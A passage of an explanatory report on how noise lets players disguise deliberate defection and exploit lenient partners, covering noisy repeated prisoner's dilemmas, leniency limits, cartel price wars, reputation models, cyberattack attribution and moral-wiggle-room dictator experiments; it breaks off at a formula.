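# Using Noise as Cover for Defection and the Exploitation of Lenient Partners

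## What it means to use noise as cover

When two rivals have agreed to show restraint and one sees a sign that the other broke the agreement, it often cannot tell a breach from an accident. For example, a cement producer that has agreed with a competitor to keep prices high might lose several large customers. The competitor may have secretly offered them a discount, or the customers may have stopped building. The same problem arises with arms treaties, and would arise if rival AI developers agreed to a pause. Retaliating could wreck a working agreement when no breach occurred, but letting the matter pass could leave a real breach unpunished, and a rival that expects leniency has a reason to breach on purpose.

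Using noise as cover means defecting because noise may keep a partner from recognizing that the defection was intentional. Noise is any chance element that stops a partner from inferring intentions from outcomes. Defection is taking the action that benefits oneself at the partner's expense, or breaking an agreed restraint. Three questions are empirical: how often people, firms and states use noise as cover, how much this harms the partners who overlook it, and when overlooking it still benefits them. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory games in which volunteers play for modest sums, so it helps to understand the games first.

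### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, ran the game with several sets of payoffs, and this report uses one of those sets throughout. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 2. If both defect, both get 0. A player who cooperates therefore gives up 2 points and adds 4 to the other player's score, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is 2.

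Defecting earns a player 2 points more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who care only about their own points and meet once will therefore both defect and get nothing, though they could have had 2 points each by cooperating.

Repetition changes this. In the experiment, each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another with the same partner, so pairs played eight rounds on average. Players who cooperate throughout can expect 16 points each. A player who defects in the first round, against a partner who then never cooperates again, gets 4 points and nothing afterwards. Under that threat, cooperation can be the better choice whenever the chance of another round is at least the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner, which here is one half. But this calculation assumes that the partner sees the defection and knows it was intentional.

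### Two kinds of error

That assumption can fail in two ways. An implementation error occurs when the action carried out differs from the one intended, as when a factory means to stay under its emissions limit but a valve sticks. An observation error occurs when the action goes as intended but others see it wrongly, as when the valve works but the sensor is faulty. Economists call it imperfect monitoring when players see only noisy signals of what others did.

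Fudenberg and colleagues studied implementation errors; in their main treatments, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the one their partner had chosen. They also describe an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette on observation errors, in which players saw a noisy number instead of their partner's action. After an implementation error, the injured player really has lost 2 points and the partner knows about the slip, whereas after an observation error the partner did nothing wrong and may not know there is anything to explain.

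Implementation errors also change the average payoffs. The experimenters showed their subjects only the payoffs without errors, but Fudenberg and colleagues give both sets:

| Intended moves | No errors | One move in eight reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 1.75 each |
| One defects, one cooperates | 4 and −2 | 3.25 and −1.25 |
| Both defect | 0 each | 0.25 each |

With errors, choosing to defect in a single round gains a player 1.5 points on average instead of 2, and the partner loses 3 instead of 4. Both figures shrink by a quarter, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is still 2. Errors cause trouble by limiting what a partner can infer.

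Suppose a player believes that nine partners in ten always mean to cooperate and one in ten always means to defect. With an error rate of 1/8, a defection in the first round has a 56% probability of being an accident, so accident is slightly more likely than intent. If the same partner defects again in the next round, the probability that both were accidents falls to about 16%. It can therefore be reasonable to excuse one apparent defection but not two, and a partner who understands this knows roughly how many defections the player will excuse.

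### Leniency and forgiveness

Leniency means not retaliating after a first apparent defection, while forgiveness means returning to cooperation after having retaliated. People mix the two up in everyday speech, but they need to be kept separate here.

Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, copies whatever the partner did in the previous round. It is forgiving, since it goes back to cooperating as soon as the partner does, but it is not lenient, since it responds to a single defection by defecting. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, is both forgiving and lenient. Grim is neither, since it cooperates until the first defection by either player and then defects for good. A lenient version of Grim waits for two consecutive rounds containing a defection before it defects permanently. Fudenberg and colleagues added lenient strategies to their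 analysis because many subjects, asked afterwards how they had played, described giving the partner "the benefit of the doubt" the first time.

Leniency gives a defector cover. Suppose a player defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones against a partner who plays tit-for-two-tats. If there are no errors, the partner never sees two defections in a row and so never retaliates. The alternating player averages 3 points a round, compared with 2 for honest cooperation, and the lenient partner averages 0. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, the same alternation averages only 1 point, because tit-for-tat answers each defection with one of its own before forgiving it. Alternation is the simplest example of an exploitative strategy, which defects as often as a lenient partner will allow without retaliating.

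### Games with one-sided power

Two other games recur in this literature. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with a second player, who cannot respond. Giving money away therefore does not earn the dictator better treatment later.

In the trust game, an investor can give money to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies it, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to return. The trustee defects by returning little, and the game is noisy when chance also affects how much the investor gets back.

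### Where the idea comes from

Biologists, psychologists and economists each arrived at a version of this idea. In his 1971 paper on the evolution of reciprocal altruism, Robert Trivers distinguished gross cheating, in which an animal or person takes a favour and returns nothing, from subtle cheating, in which the cheater reciprocates but tries to give back somewhat less than a fair return. The partner of a subtle cheater still does better in the relationship than out of it, and may find the shortfall hard to establish because the favours exchanged are of different kinds. Trivers expected natural selection to favour subtle cheating and, in response, a better ability to detect it.

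In a 1979 study of prejudice, Melvin Snyder and colleagues asked people to choose between two seats for watching a film, one of them next to a person who appeared to have a physical disability. People avoided that person more often when the seats offered different films than when both offered the same one, since a preference for the other film could explain the choice. Psychologists call it attributional ambiguity when an action has more than one believable motive. Pesch (2023), in *Understanding moral wiggle room*, reported that such ambiguity also reduces charitable giving, and traced the effect to a loosening of social norms.

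Moral wiggle room, an economists' term, is a feature of a situation that lets people act selfishly while still seeming fair to themselves or others. The term came from Dana, Weber and Kuang, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). They found that people were less generous in a dictator game when they could leave the link between their action and its result uncertain. Plausible deniability, a related idea, is the ability to blame a bad outcome on chance or on someone else without being proved wrong.

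Researchers disagree about exactly what has to be uncertain for wiggle room to exist. In the original formulation, it arises when observers cannot match an outcome to an action. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) argued in *What's moral wiggle room?* that this is too narrow, and that wiggle room depends on whether observers can infer a selfish intention. Their version seems better because it covers the seating experiment, where everybody could see where people sat and only the motive was in doubt.

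### Three claims and what would support them

The claim that noise invites defection can mean at least three things. Each requires different evidence and has different implications for whether leniency is wise.

One explanation is that noise weakens the incentive to cooperate, because honest players can be punished for accidents while dishonest ones escape punishment. When the computer reverses one move in eight, two players who always mean to cooperate have only about a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without an accident. If their partners are strict, cooperating will often fail to preserve the relationship, so players have less to lose by defecting. They could defect for this reason without caring about appearances or knowing anything about a particular partner.

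If players use noise as cover, they should defect more in repeated play as the error rate rises and the payoffs stay fixed. Fudenberg and colleagues tested this with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4. Subjects cooperated in 78% of rounds with no errors, 82% with an error rate of 1/16 and 59% with an error rate of 1/8. The drop to 59% is ambiguous, because a defection in a later round may be retaliation for someone else's accident. First-round choices avoid this problem, and they changed much less. First-round cooperation was 83%, 87% and 76% at the same three error rates, and the difference between the first and last figures was not statistically significant.

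The claim about blame is that noise can remove a psychological restraint on selfishness, either by hiding a selfish choice from other people or by letting the person making it avoid facing it. Supporting this claim requires a setting where retaliation is impossible. If people in that setting share fairly when the outcome plainly reflects their choice, but share less when chance could have produced it, with the same money at stake, fear of punishment cannot explain the difference. This is why the dictator game is useful here, and why Fahrenwaldt and colleagues exclude repeated encounters from their theory. When the same people meet again, fear of retaliation and concern for appearances both affect behaviour, and researchers cannot separate their effects by observing behaviour alone.

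A fall in giving under uncertainty is not quite enough to show that people are using noise as cover. They may give less because they dislike risk, or because a gift that might not arrive seems a poor use of money. A good experiment needs a comparison in which chance plays the same part but offers no excuse. It should also vary who is watching, since people whose selfish acts no one else could detect have only their self-image to protect. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues hold that concern for the opinion of others accounts for most of the effect, and cite earlier findings that self-image has little or no effect in these settings. Their theory also predicts that the effect should be largest in people who care a great deal about how others see them, and small in those who are so firmly selfish or generous that they would act the same way regardless.

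The third claim is that defectors target partners they know to be lenient. Of the three claims, only this one counts directly against leniency. If weak incentives are the whole problem, leniency may well reduce defection, because it stops accidents from destroying the reward for behaving well. If the problem is hidden blame, making choices more visible should help whether or not the injured party is patient. But if defectors seek out patient partners, being patient makes a partner more likely to be harmed.

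The targeting claim is also the hardest to establish. It requires showing that the same player defects more against a partner with a record of letting defections pass than against one who retaliates at once, with error rates and payoffs equal. Harm to lenient players is not enough evidence, because someone who defects against everybody also hurts them, and hurts them for longer than others because they are slow to respond. Defections that stop just short of the point where the partner would retaliate would be stronger evidence.

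In the questionnaires that Fudenberg and colleagues collected, some subjects reported defecting at first to exploit other people's leniency, then switching to cooperation. Others reported cooperating first to make a good impression, then defecting and hoping their partner would think it was an error. These answers show that the motive exists, but not that it is common or profitable. Because no subject met the same partner in two separate interactions, subjects could not choose a victim by reputation. They could rely on people in general being lenient, or find out within a few rounds whether their current partner was.

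## What game theory says about defection hidden by noise

Whether a player gains by counting on other people's leniency depends partly on how common accidents are, how much cooperation is worth and how long the relationship is likely to last. The same quantities limit how lenient a player can safely be. A player who sees an apparent defection has to consider both whether it was probably an accident and whether letting it pass would make deliberate defection worthwhile. Forgiving a probable accident can still give the other player a reason to defect deliberately.

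### The odds that a defection was an accident

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, deals with the question about accidents. Suppose a partner intends to cooperate with probability p, and an error reverses any intended move with probability e. An apparent defection then has two possible origins. Either the partner meant to cooperate and an error intervened, which has probability pe, or the partner meant to defect and did, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − e). Dividing the first by the total gives:

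probability of an accident = pe / [pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

With an error rate of 1/8 and a partner who intends to cooperate 90% of the time, the probability of an accidental defection is 0.1125 and that of a deliberate one is 0.0875, which gives the 56% chance of an accident mentioned earlier. If the partner intends to cooperate 70% of the time, the chance drops to 25%, and at 50% it drops to 12.5%. An intended defection is seven times as likely as intended cooperation to produce an apparent defection, so each apparent defection a player sees divides the odds that the partner intended to cooperate by seven. An accident is therefore the more likely explanation only if the player was more than 87.5% confident beforehand that the partner would intend to cooperate.

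The rarer accidents are, the less plausible they are as an excuse for defection. If errors reverse 1/16 of moves and a partner intends to cooperate 90% of the time, the probability that an apparent defection is an accident is only 37.5%.

The calculation assumes that the player knows p and e, and that accidents are independent. A partner can influence all three. Cooperating for a while raises other people's estimate of p, and if that estimate reaches 99%, they would put the chance that an apparent defection was an accident at 93%. Independence often fails for innocent reasons too. A valve that sticks on Monday will probably still be stuck on Tuesday, so two apparent defections in a row may come from one accident, and counting them as separate evidence would be unfair to the partner.

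### How much leniency is affordable

Suppose the partner plays generous tit-for-tat. It cooperates after every apparent cooperation. After an apparent defection, it still cooperates with probability q and otherwise defects for one round. Ordinary tit-for-tat is the case where q is zero. As before, b is the benefit of receiving cooperation, c is the cost of giving it, and d is the chance of another round. A self-interested player facing this partner can compare intending to cooperate with intending to defect as follows.

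1. Intending to cooperate raises the chance of actually cooperating from e to 1 − e. The expected cost is therefore c(1 − 2e).
2. An apparent cooperation, in place of an apparent defection, raises the chance that the partner will intend to cooperate next time from q to 1. The player's choice therefore raises that chance by (1 − 2e)(1 − q).
3. Errors also affect the partner's next move, which brings in another factor of (1 − 2e). The expected benefit is db(1 − 2e)²(1 − q).

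The partner looks back only one round, so the choice has no further effects. Cooperating pays when the benefit in step 3 is at least the cost in step 1, which simplifies to:

q ≤ 1 − c / [d(1 − 2e)b]

The limit is the same for observation errors, because one factor of (1 − 2e) disappears from both the cost and the benefit.

Fudenberg and colleagues used a 7/8 chance of another round and four benefit-to-cost ratios. With their numbers, the largest share of apparent defections that a partner can let pass without making defection profitable is:

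| b/c | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | none |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Errors make leniency more necessary but leave less room for it. When cooperation is worth four times its cost, an error rate of 1/8 lowers the limit on leniency only from 0.71 to 0.62. When cooperation is worth 1.5 times its cost, the same error rate leaves no room for leniency, since even a partner who retaliates against every apparent defection cannot make cooperation worthwhile. This fits the finding of Fudenberg and colleagues that the only equilibrium in this treatment is for both players always to defect. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.) Their subjects cooperated in only 32% of rounds in this treatment, compared with 49% to 61%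 in the other three treatments with the same error rate.

The limit can require a partner to retaliate even when Bayes' rule implies that a defection was an accident. If the ratio is 2 and the partner keeps q just under 0.24, a self-interested player will always intend to cooperate, so the partner can infer that every apparent defection is an accident. The partner must still retaliate against at least 76% of these accidents, because otherwise the player would start defecting on purpose.

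As soon as the limit is crossed, a self-interested player does best by defecting in every round, not just occasionally. If the partner lets half of all apparent defections pass at a ratio of 2, constant defection earns the player about 4 points more than constant cooperation over an average game of eight rounds, and leaves the partner about 20 points worse off. Too much leniency can therefore hurt the lenient side far more than it helps the exploiter, so a small measured gain from exploitation does not mean that the damage was small.

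Too little leniency also hurts players. When both use ordinary tit-for-tat, one accidental defection makes them take turns retaliating until another error occurs, which may lead to mutual defection instead. With an error rate of 1/8, the chance that a player intends to cooperate falls to 57% by the eighth round. For any error rate above zero, it eventually settles at 50%, though more slowly when errors are rare. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that the performance of tit-for-tat falls drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels. Molander proposed adding some unconditional generosity, which a player can do without risk of exploitation. If accidents happen 1% of the time and both players let a quarter of apparent defections pass, they intend to cooperate in 97% of rounds in the long run, compared with 50% under ordinary tit-for-tat.

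Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached a similar strategy in 1992 by simulating populations in which successful strategies spread. According to the evolutionary biology site Frozen Evolution, their strategy forgives about 30% of defections. That would be safe at a ratio of 2.5 in the table but too generous at a ratio of 2 with an error rate of 1/8, so the figure is not a general rule. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, the generous players won only with help from harsher ones, who then disappeared. A generous strategy does well among conditional cooperators, but in a population full of defectors it mostly gives points away.

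The limit depends on things a lenient partner may not know about the other player. A rival who expects the relationship to end soon has a lower d. At a ratio of 2 and an error rate of 1/8, reducing the chance of another round from 7/8 to 3/4 lowers the limit on leniency from 0.24 to 0.11, and below 2/3 no leniency is safe. The derivation also assumes that the partner will retaliate. Retaliating against a player who always intends to cooperate brings the partner no future benefit, and retaliating against one who keeps score risks provoking them. Fudenberg and colleagues note that tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in their noisy games.

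They also consider a strategy called perfect tit-for-tat, which avoids this problem. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and otherwise defects. After one accident, two such players both defect once and then go back to cooperating. The strategy forgives quickly but has no leniency. With an error rate of 1/8, it is an equilibrium at a ratio of 4 but not at 2 or 2.5.

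### Predictable leniency

Generous tit-for-tat is hard to exploit because a player can't know in advance which defections it will forgive. Tit-for-two-tats always forgives an isolated defection, so a player can exploit it by alternating between cooperation and defection. Without errors, as shown earlier, the player gains 1 point a round over honest cooperation and the partner loses 2.

Errors reduce this gain, because an accident in a round when the player meant to cooperate can produce two defections in a row and bring retaliation. Players can limit the damage if they know about their own accidents, as they did in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues. A player who defects after each actual cooperation and cooperates after each actual defection will avoid most of the unlucky pairs. The long-run averages against tit-for-two-tats, at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, are:

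| Player's strategy | No errors: player, partner | Error rate 1/8: player, partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2, 2 | 1.70, 1.77 |
| Alternate on a fixed schedule | 3, 0 | 2.17, 0.41 |
| Alternate, adjusting for own accidents | 3, 0 | 2.31, 0.34 |

Exploitation remains profitable, but the gain falls from 1 point a round to between 0.5 and 0.6.

A higher benefit-to-cost ratio does little to protect tit-for-two-tats. Defecting after a clean round leads to retaliation only if an accident happens in the next round, which has a 1/8 chance. With the same 7/8 chance of another round, honest cooperation becomes the better choice only when the benefit is about 14 times the cost. At a ratio of only 4, a partner who let apparent defections pass at random could excuse more than half of them and still make cooperation the better choice.

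Randomizing when to retaliate may work for a lenient computer program, but a government or company that retaliated against some violations and ignored identical ones at random would have trouble justifying this to its own side, and the other side might read the retaliation as hostile. The argument against tit-for-two-tats assumes that the exploiter knows the strategy and is willing to take advantage of it. Experiments with people, who often play leniently in noisy games, test both assumptions.

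### Counting over a long record

A partner can also judge the whole record and respond only when it shows more apparent defections than accidents could plausibly explain. Rubinstein and Yaari studied this in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard* (1983), using an insurer and the owner of an asset. The owner can spend money on care to reduce the risk of damage, but the insurer sees only the damage. Under a single contract that covers the whole loss, an insured owner has no reason to take care. The insurer has to charge for the extra damage, and the price may be so high that nobody buys insurance.

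When the contract is repeated, the insurer can offer better prices to clients with good claims records. It must infer from those records who has been careful, and a standard strict enough to avoid rewarding careless owners will also punish some careful ones who were unlucky. Rubinstein and Yaari showed that a suitable long-term contract can balance the two kinds of error and eliminate the inefficiency. They assumed that the insurer announces its pricing strategy at the outset and never departs from it. A real insurer might be tempted to raise prices for a client who had done nothing wrong, or to excuse a valuable client who had been careless.

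Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, did not require that commitment. A principal, such as an employer, pays an agent and sees whether each task succeeds, but not how much effort the agent makes. The principal reviews the agent's total successes at fixed intervals. If the total is satisfactory, a new review period begins. If it is poor, both sides follow their short-term interests for a penalty phase before starting again. The agent can respond in the same way if the principal stops paying as agreed. Radner compared the method to a "statistical quality control chart" and proved that it can bring sufficiently patient players as close as they like to the efficient outcome.

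A simple version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why long records help. With an error rate of 1/8, an honest player can expect 8 accidental defections in 64 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. If the partner tolerates up to 13 defections, about two standard deviations above the average, an honest player will exceed the limit only about 2.5% of the time. Each deliberate defection adds 0.75 to the expected count, because it raises the chance of an apparent defection from 1/8 to 7/8. About 7 deliberate defections bring the expected count up to the limit.

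Over 640 rounds the expected number of accidents is 80, but the standard deviation rises only to about 8.4. About 22 deliberate defections now bring the expected count to the limit. The number of defections a player can hide grows with the square root of the number of rounds. With ten times as many rounds, a player can therefore hide only about three times as many defections, and the share of rounds in which a player can hide one falls from 11% to about 3.5%.

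Even these figures overstate how often a player can defect without being punished, because a player whose expected count equals the limit will go over it nearly half the time. In the 64-round version, just 3 deliberate defections raise the chance of punishment from 2.5% to about 11%.

Resetting the record at each review restores some of the cover. Ten separate reviews of 64 rounds leave room for about 70 deliberate defections, compared with 22 in a single review of 640 rounds. Agents can also exploit good luck within a review. Radner points out that an agent who has already done very well can "coast" to the end with little effort. But longer reviews delay punishment, which weakens the threat against anyone who is impatient or likely to leave. When each round has a 7/8 chance of leading to another, only about one pair in 4,500 will reach a 64th round. Counting rules therefore suit insurers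 and long-lived treaties much better than brief encounters.

The weakest assumption is probably that the partner knows the true accident rate. Suppose a player has secretly improved its equipment and cut its accident rate to 1/16, while its partner still allows for 1/8. The player can now hide about 65 deliberate defections in 640 rounds, instead of 22. The number of extra defections it can hide grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a longer record does not help the partner detect them. A player that wants to use noise as cover therefore has a reason to exaggerate its accident rate, and the reliability of a counting rule depends on independent evidence about accidents.

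### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Cartel members usually face a worse problem, because a bad signal may not point to any particular firm. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but cannot see what the others produce. The price falls if a firm overproduces or if demand happens to be weak.

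The firms settle on a trigger price and keep to the agreed output while the market price stays above it. When the price drops below it, every firm switches for a fixed period to the output it would choose in ordinary competition, then returns to the agreed output. Overproducing raises a firm's immediate profit but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds when, for each firm, the gain from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from that added risk.

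Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly prices in which a normal week has a 2.5% chance of triggering a price war that lasts ten weeks. Normal periods last 40 weeks on average, so there is about one price war a year. Suppose that overproducing for one week would raise the risk to 7.5%. A price war costs a patient firm about eight weeks' worth of the extra profit from collusion, after allowing for later price wars that would have happened anyway. The added risk of five percentage points therefore costs the firm 0.4 weeks' worth of that profit on average. The firm will keep to the agreement if overproducing gains it less than that.

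Green and Porter write that in this equilibrium "no firm ever defects from the cartel". Every firm can infer that its rivals have kept to the agreement, so they all know that a low price means weak demand. They fight the price war anyway, because without it each firm would have a reason to overproduce in normal times. The same conflict appeared with generous tit-for-tat, but it is more extreme here because punishment is necessary even when the firms are certain that nobody is to blame.

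In this model, recurring price wars help sustain collusion, although economists had often taken them as evidence that attempts at collusion kept failing. An outsider therefore can't infer much about how often firms cheat from how often they punish, and a cartel may go through several price wars without any firm ever having cheated. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, later found that the best symmetric schemes in this setting can be very simple, with only two output levels and a division of possible prices into two groups. Firms may also give up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer or shorter.

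The most doubtful assumption is that firms will fight a costly price war when they all know that nobody cheated. Green and Porter answer, correctly, that no firm gains by holding back alone while its rivals produce at the competitive level. But cartel members can talk to each other. If they agreed to skip this price war because demand was obviously weak, they would all be better off that week, and they would have the same reason to skip the next one. A firm that expected this could overproduce and blame the market.

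Other assumptions limit where the model applies. The industry must be stable, and the firms must be unable to punish one suspect separately because they can change only their total output in a shared market. Noise must also be large enough to hide a price cut. Garrod and Olczak showed that when firms monitor their own sales and market demand fluctuates only slightly, sales fall below the agreed trigger level only if a rival has undercut the price, so monitoring is perfect. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested Green and Porter's theory in the laboratory and found that permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones did. Green and Porter thought that American railways in the 1880s fitted their assumptions well, and economists have since tested the model on the records of real cartels.

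### Reputations that wear away

A good reputation makes an accident a more believable explanation, as the calculation with Bayes' rule showed. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) examines whether a player who is only pretending to be trustworthy can keep such a reputation indefinitely. In the model, one long-lived player meets a series of others who each play once, as a shop meets its customers. The long-lived player is either a committed type that always behaves the same way, for example by always providing good quality, or a normal type that does whatever benefits it most. The customers cannot observe its effort, but they all see a public record of imperfect signals of that effort.

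Cripps and colleagues proved that the normal type cannot pretend to be the committed type forever if the committed behaviour would not be in its interest in a single encounter. In any equilibrium, the customers' belief that they are dealing with the committed type falls to zero in the long run, with probability one.

Suppose customers are 99% sure that a shop is the committed type. Good effort produces a good result 90% of the time, poor effort does so only 50% of the time, and customers expect a normal shop to skimp one time in ten. A committed shop then produces a bad result 10% of the time and a normal one 14% of the time. One bad result lowers customers' confidence only from 99% to 98.6%, so the shop can skimp today while barely harming its reputation. But the same reasoning applies every day. If the shop does skimp one time in ten, its results are slightly worse than a committed shop's,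 and over roughly 600 sales the difference lowers customers' confidence to about 50%.

The shop cannot solve this by never skimping. In the simplest equilibria, if customers expected a normal shop to behave exactly like a committed one, they would learn nothing from a bad result and would not act differently after one, so the shop would have no reason to make an effort. Some skimping is therefore unavoidable, and it eventually reveals that the shop is not committed. With perfect monitoring, a single lapse would reveal this at once, and the fear of that can keep the shop honest permanently.

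Noise cannot hide a persistent pattern of defection forever, but it can hide one for a very long time, and no single incident may ever be serious enough to justify a response. Earlier work by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had shown that a sufficiently patient player can earn nearly as much as if it were truly committed. Cripps and colleagues reconcile this with their own result by separating the short run from the long run. Average profits calculated at the start can be high even though the reputation that produces them will eventually disappear.

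The theorem assumes that the player's type never changes and that enough signals will distinguish one kind of behaviour from another. But the type can change when a company changes owners or a government loses an election. If observers think a new and more honest management might have taken over, they give old evidence less weight, and the reputation can recover. Cripps and colleagues regard this renewed uncertainty about type as the natural way to model reputations that last. A party with a poor record can also exploit this uncertainty by using a change of leadership to ask for a fresh start, whether or not anything else has changed.

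### Hiding among several suspects

In all the models so far, noise makes it hard to tell whether somebody defected. When there are several possible culprits, it can also be hard to tell who did. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies this problem with cyberattacks in mind. In its model, one defender faces several potential attackers and receives an imperfect signal about whether an attack happened and who did it. The defender gains something by retaliating against the guilty party and loses something by retaliating against an innocent one.

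Baliga and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack that never happened. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, and in a misidentification, it blames the wrong attacker. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, caused a detection failure and is an unusually clear case of using noise as cover. For more than a year, the Iranians blamed the breakdowns on faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. American investigators made a misidentification in 1998, when they attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, although the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

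The main result is that when one suspect attacks more, it becomes safer for the others to attack. Suppose two countries are equally likely to be behind an attack that could have come from either. If one becomes three times as active, the chance that the other was responsible for such an attack falls from 50% to 25%. The defender is now less likely to retaliate against the quieter country, so that country can attack more often. Baliga and colleagues describe the less suspect attackers as hiding behind the more suspect ones. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence did this deliberately during the 2018 Winter Olympics, when it routed an attack on the opening ceremony through North Korean internet addresses.

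Leniency towards one party can affect the behaviour of all the others. A defender who concentrates on its two most dangerous rivals gives smaller ones more opportunity to defect. As the smaller rivals become more active, they become more plausible suspects, which gives the original two new cover.

Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence improves when the defender detects more attacks without becoming worse at identifying the attacker, or when it has fewer false alarms. But trying to be too certain can weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender retaliates whenever it is more than 50% sure, and a certain kind of clue points to one country with 60% confidence, so the defender always retaliates. Better forensic work then divides these cases into two equal groups, one with 90% confidence and the other with 30%. The defender now retaliates only in the first group. It hits fewer innocent targets,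 but a guilty country that leaves this kind of clue now escapes retaliation in a quarter of cases, where previously it never did, so it has more reason to attack.

The backfire happens because the defender decides whether to retaliate after seeing the evidence, when its only concern is to avoid punishing the wrong party. A defender that can commit to a policy in advance does better. According to Baliga and colleagues, the best policy may be to retaliate more after some signals and less after attacks that are especially hard to attribute, rather than to be tougher in every case. The defender should be tougher on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive, either because their attacks are easy to trace or because they are sensitive to retaliation.

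The model assumes that the defender wants to punish only the guilty and that the attackers have no direct stake in one another's success. It also leaves out domestic politics and the defender's reputation. A government under public pressure might retaliate against the most unpopular suspect on weak evidence, and that suspect would then have less to gain from restraint. Allied attackers could coordinate by taking turns, so that none of them became the main suspect. The calculation also depends on the defender knowing roughly how often each rival attacks, but its estimates may come from earlier incidents that someone had disguised.

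## One-shot experiments in which chance can take the blame

The attackers and cartel members in these models want cover because somebody might retaliate. The dictator game removes that motive because the recipient cannot retaliate. Experimenters can then add a chance event that might explain a selfish outcome, without changing the payoffs, and see whether people behave more selfishly.

### A computer that may have made the choice

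In Dana, Weber and Kuang's plausible-deniability treatment, an unfair outcome could be blamed on chance. The dictator could either give both players $5 or take $6 and leave the recipient $1, so an unfair choice gained the dictator $1 and cost the recipient $4.

*Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010), which later borrowed the design, describes how it worked. In the baseline, the dictator chose the division, so a recipient who got $1 knew that the dictator had intended it. In the treatment, a computer interrupted at a random moment and chose for any dictator who had not yet decided, picking each division with equal probability. Recipients knew about the computer but never learned whether it had made the choice, so those who got $1 could not tell whether the dictator had been selfish or just slow to decide.

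In the baseline, 26% of dictators chose the unfair division. In the treatment, the computer cut off 7 of the 29 dictators, and 12 of the remaining 22 (55%) chose the unfair division.

The seven whom the computer cut off may have differed from the rest. The selfish share would have been 41% if all of them had chosen fairly and 66% if all had chosen selfishly, both above the baseline of 26%. The small sample is a bigger problem. Only five of the 19 baseline dictators chose selfishly, and a rough 95% interval for the difference between 26% and 55% runs from about zero to 57 percentage points. The result alone is suggestive, and much of its credibility comes from later experiments with other designs.

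The excuse was also surprisingly weak. Given how often the computer stepped in and how the dictators behaved, a recipient who got $1 should have seen only a 23% chance that the computer was responsible. That possibility was apparently enough for these dictators, but in a repeated game, a partner facing the same odds should still consider defection more likely than an accident.

### Choosing not to look

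In the same study's hidden-information treatment, dictators could use ignorance as an excuse. They still got $6 from option A and $5 from option B, but a coin toss had decided which of two versions set the recipient's payoffs. In one version, A gave the recipient $1 and B gave $5, as before. In the other, the recipient's payoffs were swapped, so A was best for both players. Dictators could click a button to find out for free which version they were playing.

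A dictator who does not look can choose A with a fairly clear conscience, because A and B both give the recipient $3 on average. Not looking is the selfish choice, because a dictator who looks and then picks whichever option gives the recipient $5 gives up 50 cents on average and raises the recipient's average from $3 to $5.

Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013) reports that 44% of dictators did not look at the hidden payoffs, and that 86% of those chose option A. When the players' interests conflicted, 37% of dictators chose the fair option if the payoffs were hidden at first, compared with 74% if they were visible from the start.

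Larson and Capra (2009) suspected that the button itself might explain part of this. Clicking takes a little effort and delays payment, and people tend to judge a harmful action more severely than a harmful failure to act. In their version, dictators opened one of two folders, marked to reveal or not to reveal the recipient's payoffs, so both choices took the same effort. They also made the experiment double-blind, so even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. In this version, 53% of dictators chose not to know, and fair choices in the conflict version fell from 78% when the payoffs were visible to 22% when dictators could choose whether to see them.

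This replication supports the original finding, but it was tiny. The percentages match seven fair choices out of nine with visible payoffs and two out of nine without, and a one-sided test on those numbers gives the reported significance level of 0.028. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, got a much better estimate by combining 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. Forty percent of participants avoided the information, close to the original figure. But the option of staying ignorant reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the original study's 37-point drop. The effect is real, but the first experiments probably exaggerated its size.

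### Varying how much cover there is

If people use chance as an excuse, they should act more selfishly when chance plays a larger role. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, modeled this idea and tested it. They started from an old puzzle. In the dictator game, many people give exactly half, but hardly anyone gives slightly less. Concern for fairness does not explain this, because someone who weighs fairness against money should be willing to give slightly less than half.

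In their model the dictator cares about money, about fairness and about how fair other people think the dictator is. The dictator's satisfaction is:

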